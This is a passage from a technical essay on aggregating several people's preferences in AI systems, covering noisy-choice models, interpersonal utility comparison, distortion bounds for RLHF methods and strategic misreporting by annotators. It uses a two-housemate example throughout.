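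A system can try to estimate each person's β. In the simulations of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), this worked much better than assuming β = 1 when the feedback was highly suboptimal, and overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. But the estimate needs something besides the choices, such as a limit on how large the rewards can be. Underestimating β is also no longer the safe option when the system adds several people's utilities together. If the system puts no limit on the size of rewards, halving its estimate of one person's β doubles that person's inferred utilities and therefore their weight in the sum.

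Accounting for uncertainty about the scale is not enough either. Fickinger and colleagues show that a system with a probability distribution over everyone's rewards can maximise expected welfare. But suppose the system assigns equal probability to the second housemate's utilities counting five times as much as the first's and to their counting one fifth as much. In the first housemate's units, the second's average weight is (5 + 0.2)/2 = 2.6, and plan C has the highest expected sum. In the second housemate's units, the first's average weight is 2.6, and plan A has the highest expected sum. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the system needs a common unit before it can take an average.

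### Preferences and mistakes

The noisy-choice model treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a system could infer if it made no assumption about how people go wrong. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The system observes only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, for instance one that ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour.

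Preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't work here. A very simple account of a person is that they want nothing and act by reflex. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do at each moment. A realistic account is much longer because it has to describe biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Every realistic account also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and reliably fails to get it. If the assistant believed this of the first housemate, that person's utilities would become −0.6, −0.4 and 0. The sums would then be −0.6 for A, 0 for B and 0.6 for C, so C would win.

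Unlike the freedom in v, this problem can remain even when the system watches people in many environments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists some possibilities. A designer could specify people's mistakes in advance, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future, study how the brain produces decisions, or require inferences from what people say to mostly agree with inferences from what they do.

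In a group, such an assumption can settle a dispute. Suppose one housemate often plays loud music at midnight and complains of tiredness the next day. If the assistant treats this habit as a lapse, it can turn the volume down, and both housemates seem to benefit. If it treats the habit as a real preference, it has to weigh that preference against the other housemate's sleep.

### Which comparisons each rule needs

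The missing unit and zero point matter more under some rules than others. The table shows the housemates' evening again, with two changes to the second housemate's utilities that would not affect any choice between gambles. The first housemate's utilities stay at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

| Second housemate's utilities for A, B and C | Largest sum | Highest minimum | Largest product, baselines at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
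| 0, 0.4, 0.6 | B (0.8) | B (0.4) | B (0.16) |
| Tripled: 0, 1.2, 1.8 | C (1.8) | B (0.4) | B (0.48) |
| Plus 0.5: 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 | B (1.3) | A (0.5) | B (0.36) |

Adding a constant to one person's utilities never changes the utilitarian choice, because every sum rises by the same amount. It can change the maximin choice by changing who is worst off. Tripling one person's utilities triples every product, so the order of the products stays the same. The last entry in the table depends partly on the size of the constant we added. If we added 2 instead of 0.5 and kept the baseline at the number zero, A's product would be 1.2 and B's would be 0.96. To prevent this, the baseline has to be an outcome, such as an evening with no plan, so that its utility shifts along with the others.

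The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, classified rules by which comparisons between people they need, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) developed the approach in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. To find which comparisons a rule needs, one checks which changes to people's utilities leave its choice unchanged.

| Rule | What it needs to compare between people | Changes that never affect its choice |
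|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Gains and losses | Adding a different constant for each person; multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number |
| Maximin | Levels: who is worse off | Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities |
| Nash welfare, with an outcome as baseline | Nothing | Multiplying by a different positive number and adding a different constant for each person |
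| Borda | Nothing | Applying a different increasing function to each person's utilities |

D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that if we can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of utility, only the utilitarian rule meets three conditions: it treats people alike, it favours any outcome that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and it ranks two outcomes using only the utilities in those two. Sen showed that if we can't compare people at all, Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies, even when we know the size of each person's own gains. The theorem says roughly that a rule meeting similar conditions must let one person dictate the result. Nash welfare avoids this because its ranking of two outcomes also depends on a third, the baseline. A designer who picks it to avoid comparing people therefore has to defend a choice of baseline instead.

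### Putting everyone on one scale

Harsanyi's theorem, a famous argument for adding people's utilities, leaves open how much weight each person gets. A designer who wants to add utilities can impose a common unit. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens rescale each person's utilities so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, then add them. They derive this method from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Fickinger and colleagues instead assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue that giving everyone's utilities the same variance is the best way to give everybody an equal say.

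These methods can disagree. Suppose one person values three options at 1, 0.9 and 0, and another values them at 0.1, 0 and 1. The totals after rescaling are:

| Method | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range from 0 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Sum to one | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Equal variance | 2.45 | 2.00 | 2.22 |

Making the utilities sum to one divides the first person's by 1.9 and the second person's by 1.1, so the first person loses influence for liking two of the options. This method also needs a zero point, which choices between gambles do not supply. Scaling to equal variance gives the same result as range scaling here because the two people's utilities are equally spread out. In other cases it gives less weight to people whose utilities are mostly at the extremes. For example, it would give somebody with utilities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 about 1.4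 times as much weight as somebody with 1, 1, 0 and 0, whereas range scaling would weight them equally.

The results of all three methods also depend on which options are on the list. With range scaling, the housemates' assistant picks B. Suppose a karaoke evening is added, which the first housemate values at −1.4 and the second at 0. The first housemate's utilities for A, B and C become 1, 0.9 and 0.7, because the scale now extends down to karaoke and the differences among the three plans shrink. The second housemate's remain 0, 0.67 and 1. Plan C now wins with 1.7 against 1.57 for B. Adding an option that nobody was going to choose has given the first housemate their least favourite of the original plans, because they dislike karaoke so strongly.

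A deeper objection is that rescaling treats weak preferences as if they were strong. If one person slightly prefers jazz to folk and another gets migraines from jazz, range scaling counts the two preferences equally. The method could be defended as a way to give people equal influence. One person, one vote also ignores how much people care, and we often think it fair. But equal influence doesn't guarantee that the option with the highest sum has the largest total benefit.

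*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) explains why having everybody rate the options on the same scale isn't enough to make their ratings comparable. People can use the same scale differently, and an average favours whoever gives more extreme scores. The paper suggests that translation may be an exception, because showing every annotator a correct and an incorrect translation arguably gives them all the same endpoints. It is hard to think of similar shared endpoints for an evening's entertainment.

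### Whether there is anything to compare

Some economists and philosophers think that more data could not supply the missing unit. Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation could establish that one person gets more satisfaction than another. In a later article, he retold a story in which an Indian official explained utilitarianism to a Brahmin, who objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for this view but did not see how to refute it scientifically. He thought political calculations should usually treat people as if they were equal, and regarded this as an ethical principle.

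Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asked how one person's well-being could be compared with another's if being well off means getting what one prefers. He argued that the best candidate is to compare how high an outcome falls within each person's own range of preferences, which is range scaling again. He found this unconvincing as a comparison of how well people's lives are going, and took it as a reason to reject the idea that well-being is preference satisfaction. His conclusion is awkward for assistance games, which define a person's utility by that person's own preferences.

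John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, replied that if two people are alike in every relevant way we can observe, we have no good reason to suppose that one of them secretly feels everything ten times as strongly. We make a similar assumption whenever we believe that other people have minds. This is a good answer to the Brahmin, but it helps less when people differ visibly, for example when one chooses more carefully or complains more loudly.

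Another reply starts from everyday judgement. Most people would agree that the migraine matters more than the slight preference for jazz, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements about each other's preferences often agree. They infer that people share assumptions not learned from observation alone. A designer could build the same assumptions into a system so that its comparisons resemble ours. This wouldn't satisfy Robbins, who could say that people share an ethical outlook and not a measurement. But the assistant must still choose a plan for the evening, and a designer who refuses to compare the housemates will sometimes favour one of them anyway.

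### Measuring strength of preference

Recent work tries to learn how strongly people feel by collecting more than their choices or by modelling the choices differently. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It starts from direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. The standard version uses the same value of a parameter, β, for every comparison. *MixDPO* learns a distribution of values for β and interprets β as strength of preference.

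Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO partly on PRISM, a dataset of judgements by more than 1,500 people about conversations that include controversial topics. Another language model compared each trained chatbot's answers with those of a baseline chatbot. With one small model, the share of wins rose from 51.1% under the standard method to 62.3% under the better of two versions of MixDPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the same version won 58.2% of comparisons, against 69.3% for the standard method and 71.7% for the other version. So MixDPO can help, but the results depend on the data and the form of β's distribution. The results also don't show whether β measures strength of preference. A wide distribution could mean that some annotators care more, or that some are more careful. Imai and colleagues note that their model assumes everyone has the same underlying reward and differs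 only in how sensitive they are to it. It therefore can't represent housemates who want opposite things.

Response times add new information, because people tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other accumulates, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold a. If r is the difference in reward between the options, then

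P(person picks the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar)), and

average decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r.

From choices alone, we can estimate only the product ar, just as we could estimate only the product of β and utility. But decision time depends on a and r differently, so choices and decision times together can separate caution from strength of preference. Suppose two people each pick their preferred option 88% of the time, so that ar = 1 for both. If a = 1 and r = 1, the average decision takes 0.76 seconds. If a = 2 and r = 0.5, it takes 3.05 seconds. The slower person is more cautious and has a preference half as strong.

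This conclusion depends on both people having the same amount of noise in their thinking. If the slower person's noise were twice as large, then a = 4 and r = 1 would produce the same choices and times, and the two people would have equal stakes. Sawarni and colleagues fix the noise for everyone, treat a as known in their main analysis, and assume one reward function for all users. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) allows different types of people to have different rewards, but gives them all the same threshold and noise. The common unit comes from those assumptions. People also take different amounts of time to read the options before they start deciding, which affects their response times.

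*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward function to give larger reward differences to those answered faster, which avoids comparing one person's speed with another's. In tests with simulated choices and response times, where each group of comparisons had its own random speed, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry learning using 61–83% as much data. It can help a system learn that the first housemate cares more about music than about dinner, but it was not designed to show whether that housemate cares more about music than the second does.

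To compare the housemates, the system needs a reference point that means the same to both. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows mathematically how this could work. Comparisons alone can't determine the zero point of the reward or the joint scale of reward and noise, so the method also uses judgments of whether each answer clears two fixed thresholds. If m is an answer's average score and s is the spread, the chance of clearing a threshold t is Φ((m − t)/s), where Φ is now the normal distribution function from the mean-and-variance model. Two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns. With thresholds at 0 and 1, for example, an answer that clears them 84% and 50% of the time has m = 1 and s = 1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly proves that a suitable set of comparisons can fix the scale if certain margins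 are already known in fixed units of reward.

For several principals, the thresholds would have to be something like "acceptable" and "excellent", and the housemates may not mean the same thing by either word. The assistant could use money as a fixed unit by asking how much each would pay for their favourite plan, but if one earns ten times as much as the other, an offer of twenty pounds from each does not show that they care equally.

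## How much must the system observe of each person?

Even if the housemates' utilities are on a common scale and neither tries to mislead the assistant, the assistant still has to observe enough to find the plan with the highest total utility. It often needs a different kind of evidence, because more of the same kind would leave the same gaps.

### Favourites are not enough

Perfectly consistent housemates only ever choose A or C, however many evenings the assistant watches. If it picks one of those instead of B, total utility is 0.2 lower every evening. It can't safely guess B either, because two people who value their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0 would make the same choices, and B would then be worth nothing to either of them.

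Fickinger and colleagues proved a general version of this for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In each round of their game, the robot either picks an option itself or lets one of the people pick. It sees what that person picks but not how much anyone enjoys it. Regret is the utility lost over all rounds, compared with picking the best option every time. The robot lets people pick for a while and then commits to one option. With one perfectly consistent person, its regret is zero, since the person picks the best option and the robot copies it. With several people, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for some utilities. This happens with the housemates, where regret is 20 after 100 evenings.

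A single person who makes mistakes is not much harder to help. Fickinger and colleagues cite a result by Chan and colleagues that copying the person's most common choice keeps total regret finite over endless rounds, if the person picks the best option more often than any other. With several people, mistakes can help the assistant learn. At β = 5, the first housemate picks B often enough for an assistant that knows β to work out that B is only 0.2 worse than A. At β = 50, the housemate would pick B about once in 22,000 evenings, so the same inference would take decades.

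### Drawing out a full ranking

The robot can learn more by not carrying out the same choice twice for the same person. In an algorithm by Fickinger and colleagues, the robot makes M passes through the group, where M is the number of options. On each pass everybody chooses an option, and the robot carries it out only if that person has not chosen it before. People would rather have good things sooner than later, so they start with their favourite and work down. An option earns 1 point when somebody chooses it on the first pass, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. After each pass, the robot has a probability of 1 − 2^(−1/M) of stopping and picking an option uniformly at random. The probability that this never happens is (2^(−1/M))^M = 1/2, and the robot then picks an option with probability proportional to its points.

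The housemates choose A and C on the first pass, both choose B on the second, and they choose C and A on the third. A and C each end up with 4/3 points, and B has 1. The expected total utility of the final choice is about 0.66, only slightly better than always picking A. The algorithm hedges rather than favouring B, which is both housemates' second choice, because rankings don't show how much they value it. They would give the same rankings if each valued their favourite at 0.9 and B at 0.1, and B's total would then be 0.2, against 0.9 for A.

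What it offers is a limit on distortion, which is the best achievable total utility divided by the total a method achieves, in the worst case consistent with what it observed. The proof is short. Assume, as Fickinger and colleagues do, that each of the N people has utilities that add up to 1. Someone's t-th choice can be worth at most 1/t to them, because they have t options at least that good. So every option earns at least as many points as its total utility. Let W be the total utility of the best option, and let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. The robot hands out N × H points altogether, so the points lottery picks the best option with probability at least W/(NH), and its expected total is at least W²/(NH). The uniform choice has an expected total of N/M. Since the robot uses each half the time,

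expected total ≥ ½ × [W²/(NH) + N/M] ≥ W / √(MH).

The last step uses the fact that the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product. The distortion is therefore at most √(MH), which grows like √(M log M). With 100 options, this bound is about 23, compared with 100 when the same reasoning is applied to a purely random choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that when people choose without noise, no rule based on rankings can guarantee distortion better than order √M, even with lotteries and normalised utilities. The algorithm is close to that limit. However, it needs every person to go through every option, which is reasonable for three evening plans but impossible for all the answers a chatbot might give.

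### Equal win rates, unequal utility

Chatbot developers instead collect comparisons, often only a few from each person. With enough noisy comparisons from one person and a known β, a system could recover that person's utilities apart from the zero point. But if it has only one answer from each of many people, it can observe only the overall win rates, which do not determine total utility.

Here are two populations who compare x and y with β = 5:

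| | Utility of x | Utility of y | Chance of picking x |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population: 20% of people | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| First population: 80% of people | 0 | 0.1 | 38% |
| First population: average | 0.20 | 0.08 | 50% |
| Second population: 20% of people | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| Second population: 80% of people | 0.1 | 0 | 62% |
| Second population: average | 0.08 | 0.20 | 50% |

Both populations split evenly between x and y, but x is about 2.5 times better for the first and y is 2.5 times better for the second. Each minority member's preference is ten times as strong as a majority member's but has only about four times as much influence on the win rate. It moves that person's chance of picking x about 49 percentage points from 50%, while a majority member's preference moves it about 12.

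Halpern and colleagues explain that one can construct such pairs whenever the chance of preferring x is not a linear function of the difference in utility. If it were linear, the average win rate would directly measure the average difference. Gölz and colleagues mention a simpler model, studied by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each person votes for an option with probability equal to its utility, so the vote totals are unbiased estimates of total utility. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic curve flattens out, so the average win rate does not directly measure the average difference in utility.

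*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that we therefore can't rely on standard training to produce the chatbot that maximises people's average reward, because we could work backwards from that chatbot to the average reward.

### How much utility can be lost

A method that can't find the best option might still find a good one. Gölz and colleagues measured how far it can fall short. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everybody follows the noisy-choice model with the same β. If each person makes one comparison, and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

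D = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. Their proof extends the example in the table. A small minority loves one special option, and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. With the right numbers, every pair of options splits people evenly, so a method can find the special option only by luck.

Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. Its distortion is exactly D. Bradley–Terry learning, which ranks options by the Borda rule, can do worse. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is at most D², and that for large β its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning.

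| β | Chance of picking an option that is better by 0.1 | Nash learning, worst case | Bradley–Terry learning, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.0 | 25 |
| 20 | 88% | 10 | 100 |

The proof for Nash learning shows where the loss comes from. Write U(x) for the average utility of x. The logistic curve is steepest where the two utilities are equal, so a unit of utility for x can raise its win rate by at most β/4. A unit of utility for y lowers it by at least βk, where k = (1/β) × (1/(1 + exp(−β)) − 1/2) is the curve's average slope from 0 to β. Together these give

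P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β × (U(x)/4 − k × U(y)).

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any alternative, including the best option. Substituting the policy for x and the best option for y therefore makes the left side at least zero, so the best option's utility is at most D = 1/(4k) times the policy's.

Distortion gets worse as people become more consistent, because the system can then learn less from their choices about how much they care. A developer still shouldn't want careless annotators. As β approaches zero, D approaches 1, but the answers become almost random, and the system needs far more of them to measure the win rates accurately.

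These bounds assume that the system may pick any option. In practice, developers limit how far training can move a chatbot from its starting behaviour. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best policy within that limit, but Bradley–Terry learning can then have a distortion that grows exponentially with β. For example, suppose β = 10 and almost everybody values option a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. One person in 5,000 values b at 1 and the others at 0. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the scores of a and b depend mainly on how often each beats c. Option b does so about 2.5 times in 10,000, against 2.2 for a, because the few people who love b nearly always pick it. So b gets the higher score, although a is 500 times better on average. If the chatbot's starting behaviour almost never includes c, and training can't change that, the chatbot must choose between a and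 b, and it picks b.

This example requires c to appear tens of thousands of times as often as a or b. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly Bradley–Terry learning can do when the compared options come from the chatbot's own starting distribution, a condition that would rule out this example. They also worry about public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The leaderboard fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all users' votes, so its top model could be much less useful on average than one ranked below it. These results all describe worst-case losses that the data cannot rule out, and a typical population may lose much less.

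### One answer from each person, or two

The utilitarian rule requires only averages. Other rules depend on how utility is spread across people, which one comparison per person can't show. Suppose an assistant controls the temperature and music in two shared offices. In the first, half the staff want it warm, half want it cool, and nobody cares about the music. In the second, half want loud music, half want quiet music, and nobody cares about the temperature. If people who don't care pick at random, the staff in both offices split evenly on every question about temperature, music or a mixture of the two. But a warm room would make half the first office miserable and bother nobody in the second. The average effect is zero in both, so warming the room makes no difference under the utilitarian rule, but applying a rule that protects the worst-off requires knowing which office it is.

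Two linked answers from each person are enough to tell the offices apart. The assistant asks everybody to choose between "warm and slightly loud" and "cool and slightly quiet", and then between "warm and slightly quiet" and "cool and slightly loud". In the first office, each person picks warm both times or cool both times. In the second, people choose based on the music, so anyone who picks warm the first time picks cool the second time. Each question on its own still splits people evenly, so the assistant needs to know which two answers came from the same person.

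Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, proved that this works in general under certain assumptions. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, with a vector of weights θ. Every θ has length one, and the system can ask about any direction in feature space. Let q be the difference in features between the two options in a question, also scaled to length one. A person says yes to q if θ · q is at least zero. Then

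average θ = (1/c) × average over random q of [share of people who say yes to q] × q,

where c is a positive number that depends only on how many features there are (1/π for two). If we add up the directions to which one person says yes, everything at right angles to θ cancels by symmetry, leaving a vector that points along θ. Averaging over people gives the average θ, which is all the utilitarian rule needs.

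So one comparison per person is enough to maximise total utility here, although Gölz and colleagues proved that it isn't in general. The results differ because this one normalises every θ to the same length, which assumes that everybody cares equally strongly overall. Someone who barely distinguishes x from y must then care a lot about something else, and the system can discover this by asking other questions. In the example with two populations, x and y were the only options, and the majority could care little about everything.

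Ge and colleagues show that two comparisons per person are always enough to identify the entire distribution of θ, including relationships among three or more features. With only two, the system needs more people to reach the same accuracy than if it asked each person more questions. From the distribution, it can approximate Nash welfare, or maximise average utility minus a penalty for how widely utilities vary. It can also select a short menu from which everybody takes the item they like best. Maximin is harder to optimise from a sample, since the worst-off person may belong to a group too small to appear in it.

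A single graded answer can replace the second question. If people report only strong preferences, half the first office will say they strongly prefer warm to cool, and nobody in the second will. This works only if "strongly" means the same thing to everyone. The system could also ask each person to choose the best of three options, a method Halpern and colleagues attribute to Cherapanamjeri and colleagues. This resembles two linked comparisons, because the person prefers the chosen option to both of the others.

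Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reached the same conclusions about one and two comparisons for people whose choices are noisy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites that work as a reason to collect richer feedback than a choice between two answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that forced choices can create apparent disagreement, because someone with no preference still has to pick an answer. A "no preference" button would remove some of that ambiguity.

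Ge and colleagues observe that developers typically discard the identifiers that link an annotator's answers. Developers could easily preserve these links without revealing who anyone is by keeping an anonymous label for each annotator. The training method would also have to use the links. Gölz and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry and Nash learning have a worst-case distortion of at least D even when each person makes several comparisons, because both methods use only the overall win rates.

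### Learning what people have in common

Two answers per person can be enough to describe a population, but they provide little information about any one member. To serve particular people, a system needs more answers from each of them, unless it can reuse what it has learned from others. Suppose a reward function has 100 weights. Learning it separately for 1,000 people means estimating 100,000 numbers. If everybody's weights are a mixture of the same five patterns, the system only has to estimate 500 numbers for the patterns and five for each person, or 5,500 in total. Halpern and colleagues describe several methods of this kind, which can learn a new person's preferences from a handful of answers. Other methods divide people into groups, by demographics or by their answers, and learn one reward function for each group.

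Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, apply the idea to simulated robots and vehicles. Their method, P3L, first trains a network to summarise each course of action as a list of features. For every comparison in an anonymous dataset, it subtracts the features of the rejected behaviour from those of the preferred one. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite, because one driver may like speed and another may dislike it. When a new user arrives, the system asks for some comparisons and gives direction wᵢ a weight proportional to

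exp(average log-probability of the user's answers if wᵢ were their reward).

The weights add up to one, and the user's reward function is the weighted sum of the directions. The system can then train a policy for that user. Kalra and colleagues report that P3L predicted new users' preferences more accurately than an earlier method, variational preference learning, and took fewer resources to train. The earlier method also requires a record of which annotator gave each answer and a fixed number of answers from each new user. Kalra and colleagues mention another approach, by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, that learns a set of reward functions, each making a different trade-off among several objectives.

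The crowd's answers may contribute less to P3L than its description suggests. Reversing somebody's answer turns a difference d into −d, and principal component analysis treats the two alike except for their effect on the average. If the crowd splits evenly on everything, the average is zero, and the directions it finds depend only on which behaviours the dataset compares. This fits Ge and colleagues' result that single anonymous comparisons can't reveal how preferences are spread. Most of the information about what a new user wants must come from that user's own answers.

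P3L serves one user at a time. Adding several users' rewards would raise the problem of scale again, because weights on opposite directions partly cancel. If one user's answers put 80% of the weight on "fast" and 20% on "slow", the net weight is 0.6 toward "fast". Another user with a 60–40 split has a net weight of 0.2 and would count a third as much in the sum, perhaps only because their few answers were less clear. Shared patterns also work badly for anyone whose preferences don't fit them. If nobody in the original dataset minded motion sickness, the system may have no direction that represents it, and asking a passenger more questions won't add one.

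### Choosing whom to ask

A developer who can afford only some human answers has to decide whose to collect. Having a language model predict each person's answers can save money, but the predictions are better for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, a method for allocating a limited number of questions.

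Each person i gets an accuracy score Aᵢ, equal to 1 minus the average squared error in the labels that represent them. A label from the person has no error. The method then treats accuracy as something to distribute among people, and maximises

sum over people of wᵢ × (Aᵢ + 0.5)^ρ / ρ.

The weight wᵢ lets a developer prioritise a chosen group. At ρ = 1, the method maximises weighted average accuracy. Lower values of ρ favour people whom the labels represent badly, and when ρ is negative enough, the method protects whoever has the lowest score, as maximin does for utilities. In their main comparison, Ding and colleagues used ρ = −5 and gave members of the priority group double weight. At that setting, improving the accuracy of someone with a score of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9, so a badly represented outsider can take priority over a well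 represented member of the priority group.

The system doesn't know its errors in advance, so it estimates them using other models' predictions. If the original model gives a 90% chance that a person prefers the first answer, and three reference models give 30% on average, the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If they also give 90%, it is only 0.09. The system repeatedly asks the question with the largest estimated gain and updates that person's score. Ding and colleagues proved that this procedure maximises the estimated objective exactly. Each question improves only one person's score, and further questions to the same person bring smaller gains, so choosing the best question first never rules out a better combination later. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the estimates are accurate. If all the models are wrong about somebody in the same way, their predictions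 will agree, and the system will estimate little gain from asking.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on six collections of role-played characters with synthetic preferences and on four regional subsets of OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice opinion questions. The system could obtain true labels for 20% of the comparisons, and a random 10% of the people formed the priority group. They then trained chatbots on four of the role-play collections and measured how well the chatbots predicted preferences. When the method gave priority to that group and to badly represented people, it closed 75–86% of the average gap between a chatbot trained only on the model's labels and one trained only on true labels. It also did better than choosing questions at random or choosing those the original model was least certain about, both for the characters in the training data and for new ones.

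In these experiments, the researchers hid existing labels and revealed them when the method requested them, instead of asking people questions. Real people get tired, change their minds and sometimes refuse to answer, and this method would send the most questions to those whose preferences the models predict least accurately. The accuracy score measures how well the data represent a person, not how much that person benefits, so an assistant could predict both housemates' preferences perfectly and still pick A every night.

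## Will people still show their real preferences when they compete for the system's help?

So far the housemates have behaved as if nobody were learning from them. Once they know that the assistant uses their behaviour to choose for both of them, each has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the assistant asks each housemate to divide one point of utility among the three plans, and picks the plan with the largest reported sum. The first housemate can report honestly (0.6 for A, 0.4 for B, 0 for C) or claim to care only about A. The second can report honestly or claim to care only about C. Their real utilities are then:

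| | Second is honest | Second exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| First is honest | B: 0.4 each | C: 0 for the first, 0.6 for the second |
| First exaggerates | A: 0.6 for the first, 0 for the second | Coin toss between A and C: 0.3 each on average |

Exaggerating is better for each housemate whatever the other does. But if both exaggerate, each gets 0.3 instead of the 0.4 they would get if both were honest. Giving everybody the same number of points to divide among the plans doesn't help, because they can still exaggerate by moving points from one plan to another.

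Chatbot annotators can do something similar. In the earlier example with three answers, pooled training ranked y first, with an average of 72.5% against 70% for y′. A quarter of the annotators ranked y′ first, y second and z last. If they all pretend that y is the worst, y falls to 60% and y′ wins. y′ would still win if only slightly more than 5% of all annotators did this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* concludes that collecting feedback is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who act in their own interest.

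### Demonstrations as votes

Ideally, the rule would be straightforward, meaning that each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, so nobody gains by guessing how the others will behave. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that a rule that doesn't use chance can be straightforward only if one person dictates the outcome or there are at most two possible outcomes. His proof assumes that people may have any preferences over the outcomes.

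In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. Such a rule is straightforward only if it is a lottery over unilateral and duple rules. In a unilateral rule, one person chooses from a set of options, which may themselves be lotteries. In a duple rule, only two outcomes are possible.

Gibbard's theorems don't require ballots. They apply to any procedure in which people act and their actions together determine the outcome, so Fickinger and colleagues could apply them to demonstrations. Person i demonstrates a course of action τᵢ, and the system responds with

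g(τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_N),

a lottery over the courses of action it might take. If there are finitely many situations, actions and steps, there are finitely many possible demonstrations, and each works like a way of filling in a ballot. It makes no difference whether the system infers reward functions along the way. A person who tidies the kitchen while a household robot watches is casting a vote on what the robot will do later.

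The housemates' assistant could toss a coin and let the winner choose. This is simple, but it gives each housemate 0.3 on average and never selects B. The assistant could also limit the choice to two plans and hold a vote, but this works well only if it happens to keep the right two.

The theorems show that every other rule leaves somebody, for some preferences, without a strategy that is always best. They don't show how often this happens, and they assume that people could have any preferences. Voting theorists often avoid the problem by assuming that each person has one ideal outcome and likes others less the further they are from it. Auction theorists avoid it by letting people pay. Fickinger and colleagues thought that neither approach suited demonstrations, since real tasks often have several good solutions and their model has no payments. They also showed that it can be easy in practice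 to work out a lie that gets someone a better outcome.

### How to mislead a feature-matching system

Many systems learn from pooled demonstrations by matching features. If the system assumes that everybody is a noisy planner with the same linear reward, the reward that best explains the data makes the system's average features equal to the average features of the demonstrations. Let φᵢ be the features of person i's demonstration. The system then aims for

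(φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_N) / N.

Suppose person i wants this average to equal some target. Multiplying by N and moving the others' demonstrations to the other side gives

φᵢ = N × (desired average) − (sum of the others' features).

For example, suppose two people share a household robot, and the feature is the share of its time it spends in the kitchen. One person wants 0.8, and the other has shown 0.2. To bring the average to 0.8, the first would have to show 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. A share can't exceed 1, so the best available lie is 1, which moves the average from 0.5 to 0.6. If the other person wants 0.2 and responds in the same way, they show 0 and the average returns to 0.5. The robot has then lost information, because somebody who wanted 0.6 would also have shown 1.

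In a group of ten, one person who exaggerated from 0.8 to 1 would move the average by only 0.02. Small exaggerations therefore have little effect in large groups, but only if there is a limit on how extreme a demonstration can be.

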